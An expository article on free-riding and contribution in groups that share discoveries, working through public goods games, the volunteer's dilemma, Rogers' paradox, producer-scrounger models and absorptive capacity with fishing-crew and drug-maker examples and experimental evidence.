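# Free-riding and contribution in groups that share their discoveries

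## What a member can do with discoveries that everyone may use

A person free-rides on discoveries when they benefit from what a group finds out but contribute less to the search than would be best for the group. Economists developed the theory of free-riding for goods like street lighting and flood defences. The same problem arises wherever people or firms can learn from one another's results, such as when drug makers read each other's trial reports or fishing crews land their catches on the same quay.

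When one of the fishing crews tries a new kind of net, it pays for the net and loses a few weeks of good fishing while it works out the right depth and speed. If the net turns out well, the other crews see the full boxes on the quay and buy the same net the week after. Every crew is better off as long as there are enough fish for all, but only the first crew bore the burden of testing the net, and each of the others is glad it didn't have to.

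The net is a private good, but the knowledge that it works is a public good, because one crew's use of it does not diminish it and it is hard to keep other crews from using it too. *From information free-riding to information sharing* (Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) includes the fact that use does not diminish knowledge in its model of how societies accumulate knowledge. Each shared discovery gives its full benefit to every member, whereas a catch of fish would have to be divided. People can sometimes keep others from using a discovery, though doing so is burdensome and the discovery may leak. Among West Papuan hunter-gatherers, expert adze-makers teach their craft only to sons and nephews, and medieval Venice forbade its best glassmakers to leave the city.

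### Three ways of defecting

A fishing crew that wants to do less than its share can copy what the others find without searching itself. It can also search but hide what it finds, by testing nets out of sight and landing the catch at night. Or it can move to another harbour, where it neither shares its discoveries nor sees anyone else's. Writers often call all three free-riding, but the distinction matters because a remedy for one can make another worse.

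Mesoudi and colleagues assign payoffs to free riding (not searching), sharing and withholding. Searching lowers a member's payoff by c and yields knowledge worth b to whoever has it. A member who shares a find gets a reward x, perhaps reputation or a patron's money, while guarding a secret lowers the withholder's payoff by d. Everyone, including the sharer, also gets b from each shared find. Excluding that common part, the free rider gets 0, the sharer gets x − c, and the withholder gets b − c − d if the find stays secret.

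In one of their examples b is 0.2, c is 0.1, and d and x are both 0.05. The sharer then ends up 0.05 behind the free rider and the withholder 0.05 ahead, so members who imitate whoever is doing best will drift towards withholding. With x at 0.2 the sharer leads by 0.1 and sharing spreads. The value of the discovery, b, does not appear in the sharer's margin over the free rider at all, since a shared find benefits both of them equally. (This is a comparison between neighbours. A crew that asked only whether a search would leave it better off than before would count b as well, and game theory usually takes that view.)

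Suppose the harbour passes a rule that makes secrecy impossible, and x is back at 0.05. A crew that would have withheld its discoveries can no longer collect a private b. Searching would now leave it at least 0.05 behind a crew that only copies, so the rule ends its searching as well as its withholding.

A crew that leaves the group keeps b − c from its own search but loses everything the others would have shown it. A crew that stays and withholds its finds keeps both, so on these payoffs it does better than one that leaves whenever the others' shared finds are worth more to it than what it loses by guarding its own. Leaving makes sense mainly where the group charges for membership, requires disclosure, or expels withholders.

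### When contributions add up

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. The efficient level of searching is the amount that gives the group the highest total payoff. The amount of searching in equilibrium may differ from the efficient level, and the gap between them measures how much free-riding harms the group.

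The standard illustration is the linear public goods game. Four members hold 20 units each. A member can keep a unit or put it into a common project, and every unit in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four, whoever put it there. Someone who contributes g units therefore ends with

20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 units and each member gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider gets 20 + 24 = 44 and the three contributors get 24 each. Compared with full contribution, the free rider gains 12 and the other three lose 24 in total.

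Each unit contributed to the project returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the member who gave it up. The efficient total contribution is therefore 80 units, but the equilibrium is zero. The same holds for n members whenever the return to each lies between 1/n and 1. CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a classroom version from an economics teaching project, gives an example in which contributions total 60. A member who put in 15 earns 29, and one who put in 5 earns 39. This gap of 10 overstates the temptation to contribute less, because a member who cuts a contribution from 15 to 5 also shrinks the project to 50. That member ends with 35, a gain of 6, or 0.6 for each unit kept.

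That 0.6 is the same whether the others give everything or nothing, so a selfish member can ignore what they do. Real people do give, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that there is far less free-riding than traditional theory predicts. When members search for discoveries, what one gains usually does depend on what the others do. If another crew is probably going to test the net anyway, testing it too gains very little. Such choices are called strategic substitutes, meaning that the more others do, the less a member gains by doing the same.

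In the baseline model of *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production* (Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues, 2026), members divide their time between searching for themselves, which has a fixed return, and copying, whose return grows with how much the others search. A member does best to spend all their time on whichever returns more, which means they stop searching altogether when copying returns more.

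### When one finder is enough

The linear game also doesn't account for duplicated discoveries. In the game, two members who contribute 20 units each do twice as much good as one, but if two crews both establish that the net works, the group learns only what it would have learned from one of them.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules by which individual efforts produce a public good. Under summation, the efforts add up, as in the linear game. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its least diligent member provides, as when each person makes one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its most diligent member provides, as when any one person's effort might secure a single great prize. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in provision is milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse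 under the best-shot rule, because a member who shirks on a link weakens the chain he relies on himself, while one in a best-shot group can hope that somebody else will make the effort. Later experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer supported this ranking.

A discovery is a best-shot good if one searcher is sure to make it, because a second searcher would add nothing. When any one search may fail, a second searcher raises the chance of discovery, so the case lies somewhere between best-shot and summation.

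The sociologist Andreas Diekmann studied the simplest game of this kind in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose the discovery is worth 10 to each crew, and searching always finds it but reduces the searcher's payoff by 4. A crew that searches gets 6 whatever the others do. A crew that waits gets 10 if another crew searches and 0 if none does. Unlike in the linear game, the best choice depends on what the others do. A crew does better to wait if another will search, and to search if none will.

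With two crews, there are two equilibria in which exactly one crew searches. Both are efficient, with a total of 16 against 12 if both search. So self-interest is compatible with the efficient level of searching, provided that the crews know which of them should search. They can't know this if they decide at the same moment and nothing distinguishes them. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give this as the reason for studying the symmetric equilibrium, in which every member searches with the same probability, p.

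To find p, note that a crew will leave its choice to chance only if searching and waiting pay equally well. Searching pays 6. Waiting pays 10 times the probability that at least one of the others searches. With two crews that means 6 = 10p, so each searches with probability 0.6. Both wait with probability 0.4 × 0.4, and the pair misses the discovery 16% of the time. For n members, a benefit b and a cost c, Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the general solution:

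p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody searches is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

With five crews, each searches with a probability of about 0.20, and the group misses the discovery about 32% of the time. That is twice as often as in the smaller group, even though more crews would benefit from the discovery and any one of them could make it.

| Members | Chance that each searches | Chance that nobody does | Expected payoff of each | Average payoff if exactly one searches |
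|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 16% | 6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 32% | 6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 36% | 6 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 40% | 6 | 9.96 |

The column of sixes shows that sharing gives a crew no expected advantage. A crew with no neighbours would give up 4 to search, find the net and end up with 6. A crew with neighbours also expects 6, because searching for certain yields 6 and, in equilibrium, waiting must yield the same on average. Diekmann likewise found that the expected gain is no greater than a cautious player could guarantee by volunteering every time. A related result in the study of social learning is known as Rogers' paradox.

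Five crews with one appointed searcher would earn 46 together, but in the symmetric equilibrium they expect 30. About 14.6 of the missing 16 comes from occasions when nobody searches and the group loses the whole 46. The other 1.4 or so comes from duplicated effort, when two or more crews search for the same discovery.

Part of this loss comes from the crews' selfishness rather than from their failure to agree on who goes. Suppose two crews still cannot tell each other apart, but each searches with probability 0.8. They would miss the discovery only 4% of the time and expect 6.4 each. Five crews could do better by each searching with probability of about 0.47, which would give them an expected 7.7 each. Neither arrangement lasts among selfish crews, because once the others search that often, a crew expects 6 from searching but 8 from waiting in the pair and 9.2 from waiting in the group of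 five.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing a collective good. In the one-finder game, success does become less likely as the group grows, but nobody's expected payoff falls. Nöldeke and Peña show that when the good requires more than one contributor, both the chance of success and the expected payoff fall as the group grows. If it takes two crews to prove the net, with the same 10 and 4, each crew's expected payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium is about 5.2 in a group of three and about 3.9 in a group of five. With eight or more crews, the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to search.

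People in laboratory experiments do better than this. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that groups without any volunteer became rarer. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, all sixteen groups of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer. This may be partly because some people like to be the one who acts. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) estimated that 15% to 36% of its subjects were such people, depending on the cost and on whether volunteers got public credit. Even at 15%, a random group of forty would lack such a person only about once in 700 times. I would not count on a drug company to have the same preference, though, when searching means paying for a clinical trial rather than giving up a few dollars.

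Crews that meet season after season have a simpler remedy. They can take turns, and this needs no punishment. The crew whose turn it is knows that the others will wait, so it gets 6 if it acts and nothing if it waits too. The others do best by waiting. Over a full round, each of two crews averages 8 a season, and each of five averages 9.2.

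## Searching or copying when copying is free

In the one-finder game, a crew with neighbours can expect to do no better than a crew that works alone. The anthropologist Alan Rogers reached a similar result for a large population in which some members learn things for themselves and the rest copy them. Copying is free and nobody can prevent it, yet in equilibrium the average member is no better off than if copying were impossible.

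### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) examines the argument that natural selection would remove the capacity for imitation if it made animals less likely to survive and breed, so wherever the capacity exists it must be useful. Rogers imagined a species, the snerdwump, in an environment that changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps search, which means they find out, at some loss to themselves, what the environment is like now and behave accordingly. The others copy whatever a random member of the previous generation did.

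A searcher's payoff does not depend on how many others search, but a copier's does. When copiers are rare, they almost always copy searchers, so their information is only one generation old. As copiers become common, they mostly copy other copiers, and the original search may lie many generations back. If everybody copies, nobody checks the environment, and the inherited habits are no better than guesses.

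The fishing harbour can serve as an example. Suppose that new crews arrive each season and can learn where last season's crews set their nets. The fish keep either to shallow or to deep water. The right depth adds 10 to a crew's season and the wrong depth takes away 10. A search always finds the right depth and costs 5, so a searcher gains 5. Between seasons there is a 20% chance of a storm, after which the fish settle at either depth with equal odds. If a share p of crews copy, Rogers' formula gives a copier an average gain of

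10 × 0.8 × (1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p).

The formula sums over every possible age of the copier's information. The copier imitates a searcher with probability 1 − p, and its information is then one season old. It imitates a copier who imitated a searcher with probability p(1 − p), and its information is then two seasons old, and so on. Each season has an 80% chance of passing without a storm. Information from before a storm is worth nothing on average.

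| Share of crews that copy | Gain of a searcher | Gain of a copier | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 5 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| All | – | 0 | 0 |

As long as copiers earn more than searchers, more of the new crews will copy. (In Rogers' version, copiers leave more offspring.) This continues until 75% of crews copy, where every crew gains 5. The harbour would do best with slightly under half of the crews copying, but copying keeps spreading past that point because a copier still earns more than a searcher.

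Better information for copiers doesn't help either. If the chance of a storm falls to 10%, the equilibrium share of copiers rises from 75% to 89%. The extra copying cancels the whole improvement, so everyone still gains 5.

Rogers did not conclude that human culture is useless. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) points to strong evidence the other way: <br>

humans have spread across the globe in the last 60,000 years and, as Boyd and colleagues note, now occupy a wider range than any other land species. Rogers' point was that free copying alone cannot explain such success, so something missing from the model must. People have called the result Rogers' paradox ever since.

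### Dividing one's time between searching and copying

Nothing goes out of date in the baseline model of Denrell and colleagues. Each of n members has one unit of effort. A member spends a share q of it on searching, at a return of w, and the rest on copying, which returns θ times the total searching of all the others. The member's payoff is therefore

w × q + (1 − q) × θ × (the others' total searching).

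In a group of seven with θ = 0.4 and w = 0.5, a unit of copying returns 0.4 × 6 × q, or 2.4q, if each of the other six members searches at level q. If 2.4q were more than the 0.5 that searching returns, everyone would do best to stop searching, which would leave nothing to copy. If it were less, everyone would do best to search full time, which would raise the return on copying to 2.4. An equilibrium in which all members behave alike therefore requires 2.4q = 0.5, so q is about 0.21. In general, q = w/(θ(n − 1)). In this example, each member earns 0.5 however they divide their effort, the same as a member with nobody to copy.

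As in the harbour, easier copying changes nothing. If θ doubles to 0.8, members halve their searching to about 0.10 and still earn 0.5.

If all seven could commit to the same q, each would earn 0.5q + 2.4q(1 − q). This is highest at q = ½(1 + w/(θ(n − 1))), or about 0.60, where each earns about 0.88. Free-riding therefore leaves each member with about 43% less than this maximum.

Members have a strong incentive to break such an agreement. When the others search at 0.60, copying returns 1.45 per unit of effort, so a member who stopped searching altogether would raise their return from 0.88 to 1.45. The other six would lose about 0.10 each, for a combined loss equal to the free rider's gain. The first defection would therefore leave the group's total unchanged, but the total would fall if others also stopped searching.

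The group can do better than 0.88 if its members specialise. With four full-time searchers and three full-time copiers, the searchers earn 0.5 each and the copiers 1.6, an average of 0.97. But any of the four could earn 1.2 by copying the other three. Once one has switched, each remaining searcher could earn 0.8 by copying the other two, so another switches. The switching stops at two searchers, because a searcher who switched then would have only one person to copy and would earn 0.4 instead of 0.5. The five copiers earn 0.8 each and would drop to 0.5 if they searched.

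| Arrangement of the seven members | Searchers earn | Copiers earn | Average | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All search at 0.21 | – | – | 0.50 | Yes |
| Two search, five copy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | Yes |
| All search at 0.60 | – | – | 0.88 | No |
| Four search, three copy | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.97 | No |

So Rogers' paradox does not hold in a small group with settled roles, where copiers do better than they would alone and searchers do no worse. Denrell and colleagues argue that this advantage fades as groups grow. A copier's lead over a searcher can never exceed θ, the amount one full-time searcher adds to a copier's return, because a searcher could then gain by switching to copying. Suppose the group has 61 members and θ is 0.04, so that copying still returns at most 2.4. Thirteen members then search and get 0.50 each, while the other 48 copy and get 0.52 each.

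This argument requires θ to shrink as the group grows. Denrell and colleagues consider this natural because a copier's payoff would otherwise grow without limit as searchers were added. But if θ stayed at 0.4, two searchers would be enough for 61 members, and the 59 copiers would each earn 0.8. A crew's proof that a net works helps each copier as much in a large harbour as in a small one, so the advantage of copying such a discovery doesn't have to fade as the group grows. It does fade when each searcher supplies only a small part of what a copier needs.

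### Producers and scroungers

Biologists who study feeding flocks use a similar game. They call the birds that look for food producers and the birds that join others' finds scroungers. Dubois and Richard‐Dionne (2020), in *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding*, describe the standard version. A find contains F items of food. The finder eats a of them before the others arrive, and then shares the rest equally with the scroungers. In a flock of G birds that exploit one find at a time, both tactics pay equally well when the share of producers is

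a/F + 1/G.

Suppose ten birds feed on patches of 20 seeds and a finder gets 4 seeds to itself. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so three birds search and seven scrounge. The finder and the seven scroungers share the remaining 16 seeds, at 2 each. If each producer makes one find an hour, it eats 4 + 2 = 6 seeds an hour. A scrounger takes 2 seeds from each of three finds, which is also 6. If all ten had searched and left each other's finds alone, each would have eaten 20 seeds an hour.

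Scrounging does far more damage in the producer–scrounger game than copying does in Rogers' model, because the finder loses every seed a scrounger eats. The game is therefore a good model for discoveries whose value falls as more people use them, such as the location of a small shoal of fish.

The finder's share, a/F, corresponds to a head start. If the finder got 10 of the 20 seeds before anyone else arrived, six birds would search instead of three. Dubois and Richard-Dionne add that birds often make several finds at once, which spreads the scroungers out and leaves each finder with more. With an average of two finds available at a time, the formula becomes a/F + 2/G, and four of the ten birds search instead of three. The standard version predicts more scrounging in larger flocks, since 1/G falls, but in their version this depends on whether producers help or hinder one another's searching.

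Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, tested some of these predictions on great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. In each of five areas, they trained two males to slide open the door of a box of mealworms, then released the males and installed three such boxes. Electronic tags recorded every visitor. The door stayed open for one second after a bird left, and the researchers counted any other bird that arrived within that second as a scrounger.

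In the first four-week trials, 375 birds took food from the boxes, and a third of the rewarded visits were scrounging. Almost every frequent visitor used both tactics, but most clearly favoured one. One group of birds scrounged on about 27% of its visits and the other on about 86%. These preferences largely persisted over three winters, and areas with more birds had a larger proportion of scroungers.

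The division into two types looks more like the unequal equilibrium than like a flock in which every bird searches at the same rate. Birds that arrived late or learned slowly were more likely to scrounge, so differences in skill may have determined the roles. The birds that changed tactic between years all went from scrounging to producing, perhaps because they had become better at opening the box. The study did not establish the theory's central claim, that the two tactics bring equal rewards, and the birds that mostly produced made more rewarded visits.

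### How copying can raise the average

In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded that Rogers' result holds as long as copying only spares copiers the effort of searching. This is because a searcher's payoff is fixed, and members keep switching to copying until copiers do no better than searchers. Anything that helps only copiers will attract more of them. Copying raises the average payoff in equilibrium only if it makes searchers better off too.

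Boyd and Richerson proposed that it does so when people copy selectively, acting on their own evidence if it is clear and copying if it isn't. Suppose the right depth is worth 10 to a crew and the wrong depth nothing. A test costs 1 and identifies the right depth half the time. The rest of the time it gives no answer, and a crew with nobody to copy has to guess. Overall, such a crew is right 75% of the time and averages 7.5 − 1 = 6.5.

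A crew with predecessors can instead copy one of last season's crews when its own test gives no answer. If the fish change depth between seasons one time in ten, then in equilibrium three quarters of the crews test and the rest only copy. Those that test are right 90% of the time but lose 1 to testing, and those that only copy are right 80% of the time, so both average 8. The free riders lower the average, which would be about 8.2 if every crew tested, but every crew still does better than the 6.5 it would get alone.

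Selective copying depends on people being able to tell strong evidence from weak. It also has no benefit if searching always gives the right answer, as it does in Rogers' model, because a searcher then never needs to copy.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, reversed the order, so that learners copy first and search only if what they copied proves unsatisfactory. Take the original harbour example, where searching reduces a crew's gain by 5 and fishing at the wrong depth loses 10, and suppose a storm moves the fish to the other depth in one season out of ten. If every crew copies first, each has the right depth without searching in nine seasons out of ten and has to search in the other. The average gain is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, compared with 5 for crews that always search. A crew that copied and never checked would average 8, so pure copiers could not take over.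 Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy is stable unless copying is very inaccurate or reduces the gain much more than searching does, or the environment changes very often.

The figure of 9.5 depends on a crew noticing immediately, and without loss, that its nets are at the wrong depth. This is plausible for an empty net but much less so for a medicine whose side effects take years to appear. The figure also depends on the crews being unable to wait for one another. When the fish move, every crew finds its copied depth wrong in the same season and all of them search, although one search would be enough. If they could wait for another crew to search, they would face the volunteer's dilemma again.

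Copying can also be valuable because people usually display the best option they know. Suppose each crew has tried three nets of random quality and kept the best. On average, the net it uses is better than 75% of all nets, while a net picked at random is better than only 50%. A newcomer therefore gains more on average by copying a crew's net than by trying one at random, even if both take the same effort.

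*Why Copy Others?* (2010), by Luke Rendell and colleagues, reports a computer tournament with 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for an agent that had to choose among 100 behaviours whose payoffs changed over time. In every round, an agent could try out a new behaviour, observe what others were doing, or collect the payoff from a behaviour it already knew. Observations could be wrong, out of date, or of a behaviour the agent already knew. The winning entry nevertheless learned almost entirely by observing. The organisers argued that copying worked because agents tended to perform the best behaviour they knew, and so filtered the options for anyone who watched.

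The tournament still had a free-rider problem. When the organisers filled a whole population with a single entry, the entries that had done well in competition tended to produce lower average payoffs than those that had done badly. Heavy copiers had won by exploiting other entries' searching, and they had less to exploit when everyone was like them. Having good models to copy makes copying more profitable for the individual but gives no one a reason to search.

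Denrell and colleagues propose a different resolution of the paradox, in which copying requires some knowledge of one's own. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, treat the paradox as a warning about oversimplified agents, since it disappeared after modest additions to what the agents can do. Rogers had anticipated several of these additions. He noted that his copiers chose whom to copy at random, and that nobody improved on what they copied or considered the quality of the available information.

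### Finding the rabbit

The psychologists Tatsuya Kameda and Daisuke Nakanishi studied this problem using a computer game in which players guess which of two nests a rabbit is in. In *Cost–benefit analysis of social/cultural learning in a nonstationary uncertain environment* (2002), they found that groups reached a stable mix of players who paid for information and players who relied on others, as they also did in simulations. Much like the great tits, the players tended to settle into separate roles instead of all searching some of the time.

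In a second experiment, Kameda and Nakanishi (2003), in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, asked whether the chance to copy made people better off. 300 students at Hokkaido University played 60 rounds and received 30 yen for each correct guess. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds. Players could consult a search machine, which on its own led to correct guesses about 67% of the time, but they never learned where the rabbit had really been. Some players paid 15 yen for each search, while others searched for free. In each condition, some played alone, and others played in groups of six and saw three other members' guesses from the previous round.

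| | Average earnings (yen) | Correct guesses out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid searches, in groups | 877.5 | 36.4 |
| Paid searches, alone | 841.4 | 37.2 |
| Free searches, in groups | 1,263.8 | 42.1 |
| Free searches, alone | 1,210.7 | 40.4 |

Players in groups earned about 4% more than players on their own, whether searches were free or paid, whereas Rogers' model predicts no difference. When searches were free, group members earned more because they guessed better. When searches cost money, they guessed slightly worse but spent less. The averages imply that a group member bought about 14 searches and a lone player about 18, which saved the group member roughly 60 yen, more than the 24 yen lost through worse guesses.

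Kameda and Nakanishi attribute the advantage to selective copying, since a player who has searched can still follow the others when the machine's answer is unclear. They supported this with simulations in which agents could evolve to copy more or less. The populations that could copy did better across the range of conditions tested, even when fewer than 5% of their members searched. The advantage vanished when searches were perfectly accurate.

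The simulations are stronger evidence than the experiment, because a search in the experiment cost more than it was worth to a lone player. A search cost 15 yen, but a player with no idea where the rabbit was could expect it to add only about 5 yen in that round and about 13 yen in total, counting later rounds in which the rabbit had probably stayed put. A player who never searched and guessed at random would have earned 900 yen on average, more than either the groups or the lone players who paid for searches. The groups may therefore have done better partly because copying discouraged people from buying searches that weren't worth the price. The statistical test also treated all 300 players as independent, although 216 of them played in groups whose members influenced one another, so the 4% difference looks more certain than it is.

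## When copying requires knowledge of one's own

A crew that sees a full catch on the quay and buys the same net often can't do as well with it as the crew that tested it, although the models so far assume it can. If the net needs different rigging for each kind of seabed, a crew that has tested nets itself will notice what the others changed and why, but a crew that has only ever copied may rig the net wrongly and tear it on rocks.

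In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related matters. They based this partly on psychology research, including a study in which students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed.

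Research therefore produces both results and the ability to use other people's results. Cohen and Levinthal thought this could explain why some companies pay for basic research even though most of the findings become public. Doing the research keeps their staff able to follow the field and respond quickly when a competitor makes a major advance. Joining a cooperative research venture in a fast-moving field is also more expensive than it looks, because a firm must pay for enough research of its own to use what the venture finds.

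### Why leaks can encourage research

A spillover is a benefit that one party's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Economists traditionally expected spillovers to discourage research, since a firm gains less from a discovery that its competitors can use too. Cohen and Levinthal's model, which they first published in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), adds an effect in the opposite direction. A firm's knowledge in the model is

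its own research + its absorptive capacity × (what leaks from competitors + what universities and other outsiders produce).

A firm's absorptive capacity rises as it does more of its own research. The more outside knowledge there is, the more the firm gains from being able to use it.

A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose a drug maker's competitors produce 100 units of results, and a share s of everybody's results leaks out. One more unit of research gives the drug maker one unit of results of its own. It also lets the firm understand one more percentage point of what has leaked from the others, which is worth s units. But a share s of the new result leaks too, and each leaked unit helps competitors and reduces the drug maker's profits by the equivalent of L units. The extra unit of research is therefore worth

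1 + s − sL.

If competitors' gains do the firm little harm, with L at 0.4, this value rises from 1.12 to 1.48 as the share that leaks rises from 20% to 80%. If L is 1.5, the value falls from 0.90 to 0.60 over the same range. If the firm could understand everything without doing any research, the "+ s" term would disappear and leaks would always make research less attractive.

Cohen and Levinthal also predicted that firms do more research where outside knowledge is harder to learn, because a firm's own research then matters more for understanding others' work, and competitors find it harder to use the knowledge that leaks from the firm.

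Even when firms do more research, they may still do less than would be best for society, a gap that Aghion and Jaravel (2015) point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. Some of the extra spending may also produce no discoveries, because money that a firm spends only on understanding what others already know adds nothing to what the group can find out. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Hammerschmidt (2009) modelled firms that spend separately on inventing and on learning to absorb, and found that larger spillovers lead them to spend more on absorbing.

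### Copiers who must also search

Denrell and colleagues extended their model, in which members divide their time between searching and copying, to include absorptive capacity. A member who spends a share q of their time searching now earns

w × q + (1 − q) × f(q) × θ × (the others' total searching).

The only new term is f(q), the fraction of the available knowledge that the member can use, which rises with the member's own searching. In the simplest case f(q) = q, so someone who never searches can use none of it, and someone who searches half the time can use half.

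Take the same group of seven, with θ = 0.4 and w = 0.5. If everyone searches at level q, a unit of time spent copying would return 2.4q to a person who understood everything, and returns q × 2.4q to a member who understands only a fraction q. A member who moves a little time from copying to searching gives up that return. In exchange they get 0.5 directly from searching, and they also get more out of their remaining copying time, which is worth (1 − q) × 2.4q. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

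0.5 + (1 − q) × 2.4q = q × 2.4q.

The solution is q ≈ 0.66, about three times as much searching as the 0.21 that members chose when copying required no knowledge of their own. Each member earns about 0.68 instead of 0.50.

Earnings rise because copying can now return more than searching without everyone switching to it. When copying required no knowledge of one's own, both had to return 0.5 per unit of time. Now copying returns about 1.04, but a member who copied more would understand less of what they copied. Members spend 66% of their time searching and 34% copying, so they earn 0.68 on average. This meets Boyd and Richerson's condition for escaping Rogers' paradox, because being able to copy makes the people who search better off themselves.

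Members are also no longer tempted to stop searching. With free copying, a member who broke an agreement to search at 0.60 could raise their earnings from 0.88 to 1.45. When copying requires knowledge of one's own, a member who stopped searching would earn nothing.

The friction is still wasteful, because members can use only two thirds of what they copy. If they could all commit to the best level of searching, about 0.76, they would each earn 0.71, compared with 0.88 when copying is free. But they now come within 4% of the best they could do, whereas free-riding left them 43% short when copying was free.

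Copying becomes easier again in intermediate cases, where a member can use some of the available knowledge without preparation, and the rest only in proportion to their own searching.

| Part of the available knowledge that requires one's own | Searching in equilibrium | Earnings in equilibrium | Best earnings if all commit to the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Half | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
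| A quarter | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Each step down the table makes copying easier and raises what the group could earn, but lowers what it actually earns. In the first step, somebody writes a manual that makes half the knowledge accessible to anyone, and members search much less but lose only about 0.02 each. Most of the loss comes when the other half becomes accessible too.

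Making shared knowledge more valuable has a different effect from making it easier to understand. If θ doubles to 0.8, members reduce their searching from 0.66 to 0.59, but their earnings rise from 0.68 to 0.98. When copying is free, the same change leaves their earnings unchanged.

Denrell and colleagues show that the right kind of friction in copying could eliminate the loss from free-riding. Suppose anyone who searches at 0.60 or more can copy everything, but the ability to copy drops quickly below that level, to less than 60% for someone who doesn't search. When the others search at 0.60, a member who stopped searching would earn less than 0.87 (60% of 1.45), compared with 0.88 for continuing. The group then reaches the full 0.88, although few subjects are likely to have such a convenient threshold.

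Denrell and colleagues use academia as their main example of a field where people share knowledge widely and still produce it, because they need expertise to use each other's work. Denrell and colleagues also suggest that firms may need managers to direct research when knowledge is simple and easy to write down, but perhaps not when it is complex and hard to put into words. The model can't show how much of academics' effort is due to absorptive capacity, since academics also compete for credit and jobs.

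### Where the benefit of friction shrinks or disappears

The comparison between 0.68 and 0.50 assumes that all seven members behave alike. With free copying, the group could also settle into an equilibrium with two full-time searchers and five copiers, in which the seven members average 0.71. A small group with settled roles therefore does slightly better without the friction.

Friction can also be too weak to change anyone's behaviour. In an example from Denrell and colleagues, one member searches and everyone else copies, earning a return of 1 each. If people who never search can use only 90% of what they copy, the copiers' return falls to 0.9. That is still more than the 0.5 they would get from searching, so nobody searches more and the group is worse off.

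The members are also identical in the basic model. Suppose instead that people in a large group differ in their talent for copying, so that what each would get by copying if everyone else searched full time is spread evenly between 1.2 and 2.4. With free copying, the least talented 32% search and the rest copy. The average is then about 0.59, so differences in talent weaken Rogers' paradox even without friction. Requiring copiers to have knowledge of their own, with f(q) = q, raises the average only to about 0.62. If everyone had the average talent, the same requirement would raise it from 0.50 to 0.61.

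Much also depends on whether copying takes time. Denrell and colleagues consider a version closer to Cohen and Levinthal's, in which members absorb each other's discoveries without giving up any searching time, and each additional piece of knowledge is worth less than the last. With θ at 0.4, each of seven members searches only 29% as much as a person working alone but ends up with the same amount of knowledge. Everyone gains from belonging to the group even if copying requires no preparation, though absorptive capacity still increases the total knowledge each member has.

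The model has only one kind of knowledge, so any searching prepares a member to copy anything. In practice, a crew's experience with nets may be no help with sonar. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm with no background in a field may not notice the discoveries it is missing, and so may never start to catch up. People can also buy or imitate some finished products without understanding much about the discoveries behind them, and in those cases the need for knowledge does little to prevent free-riding. Arora, Cohen and Cunningham (2018), in *Inventive Capabilities in the Division of Innovative Labor*, found that more capable firms used outside knowledge to improve their own inventing, while less capable ones were more likely to bring out imitative products.

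Members of Denrell and colleagues' group also lose nothing when someone else uses their discoveries. In the drug maker's case, this would mean that L is zero. For close competitors, L can be large enough to outweigh the incentive to learn.

### Evidence from firms and industries

Most of the evidence is about whether people and firms need knowledge of their own to use what others know. Much less is about whether this need leads them to do more research, and none of the studies below measures whether it makes the group better off.

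Cohen and Levinthal tested the effect on research spending with data on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, in 151 lines of business, from 1975 to 1977. They combined each unit's research spending, as a percentage of its sales, with the results of a survey that the economist Richard Levin and colleagues had conducted among research managers. About 24% of the firms did no research in at least one of those years.

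They had no direct measure of how hard outside knowledge was to learn, so they assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because it is less aimed at the firm's needs. The managers rated the relevance of eleven scientific fields on a seven-point scale. An extra point for a basic science went with research spending higher by about 0.19% of sales, while an extra point for an applied science went with spending lower by about 0.08% of sales. This fits the prediction that harder learning calls for more research.

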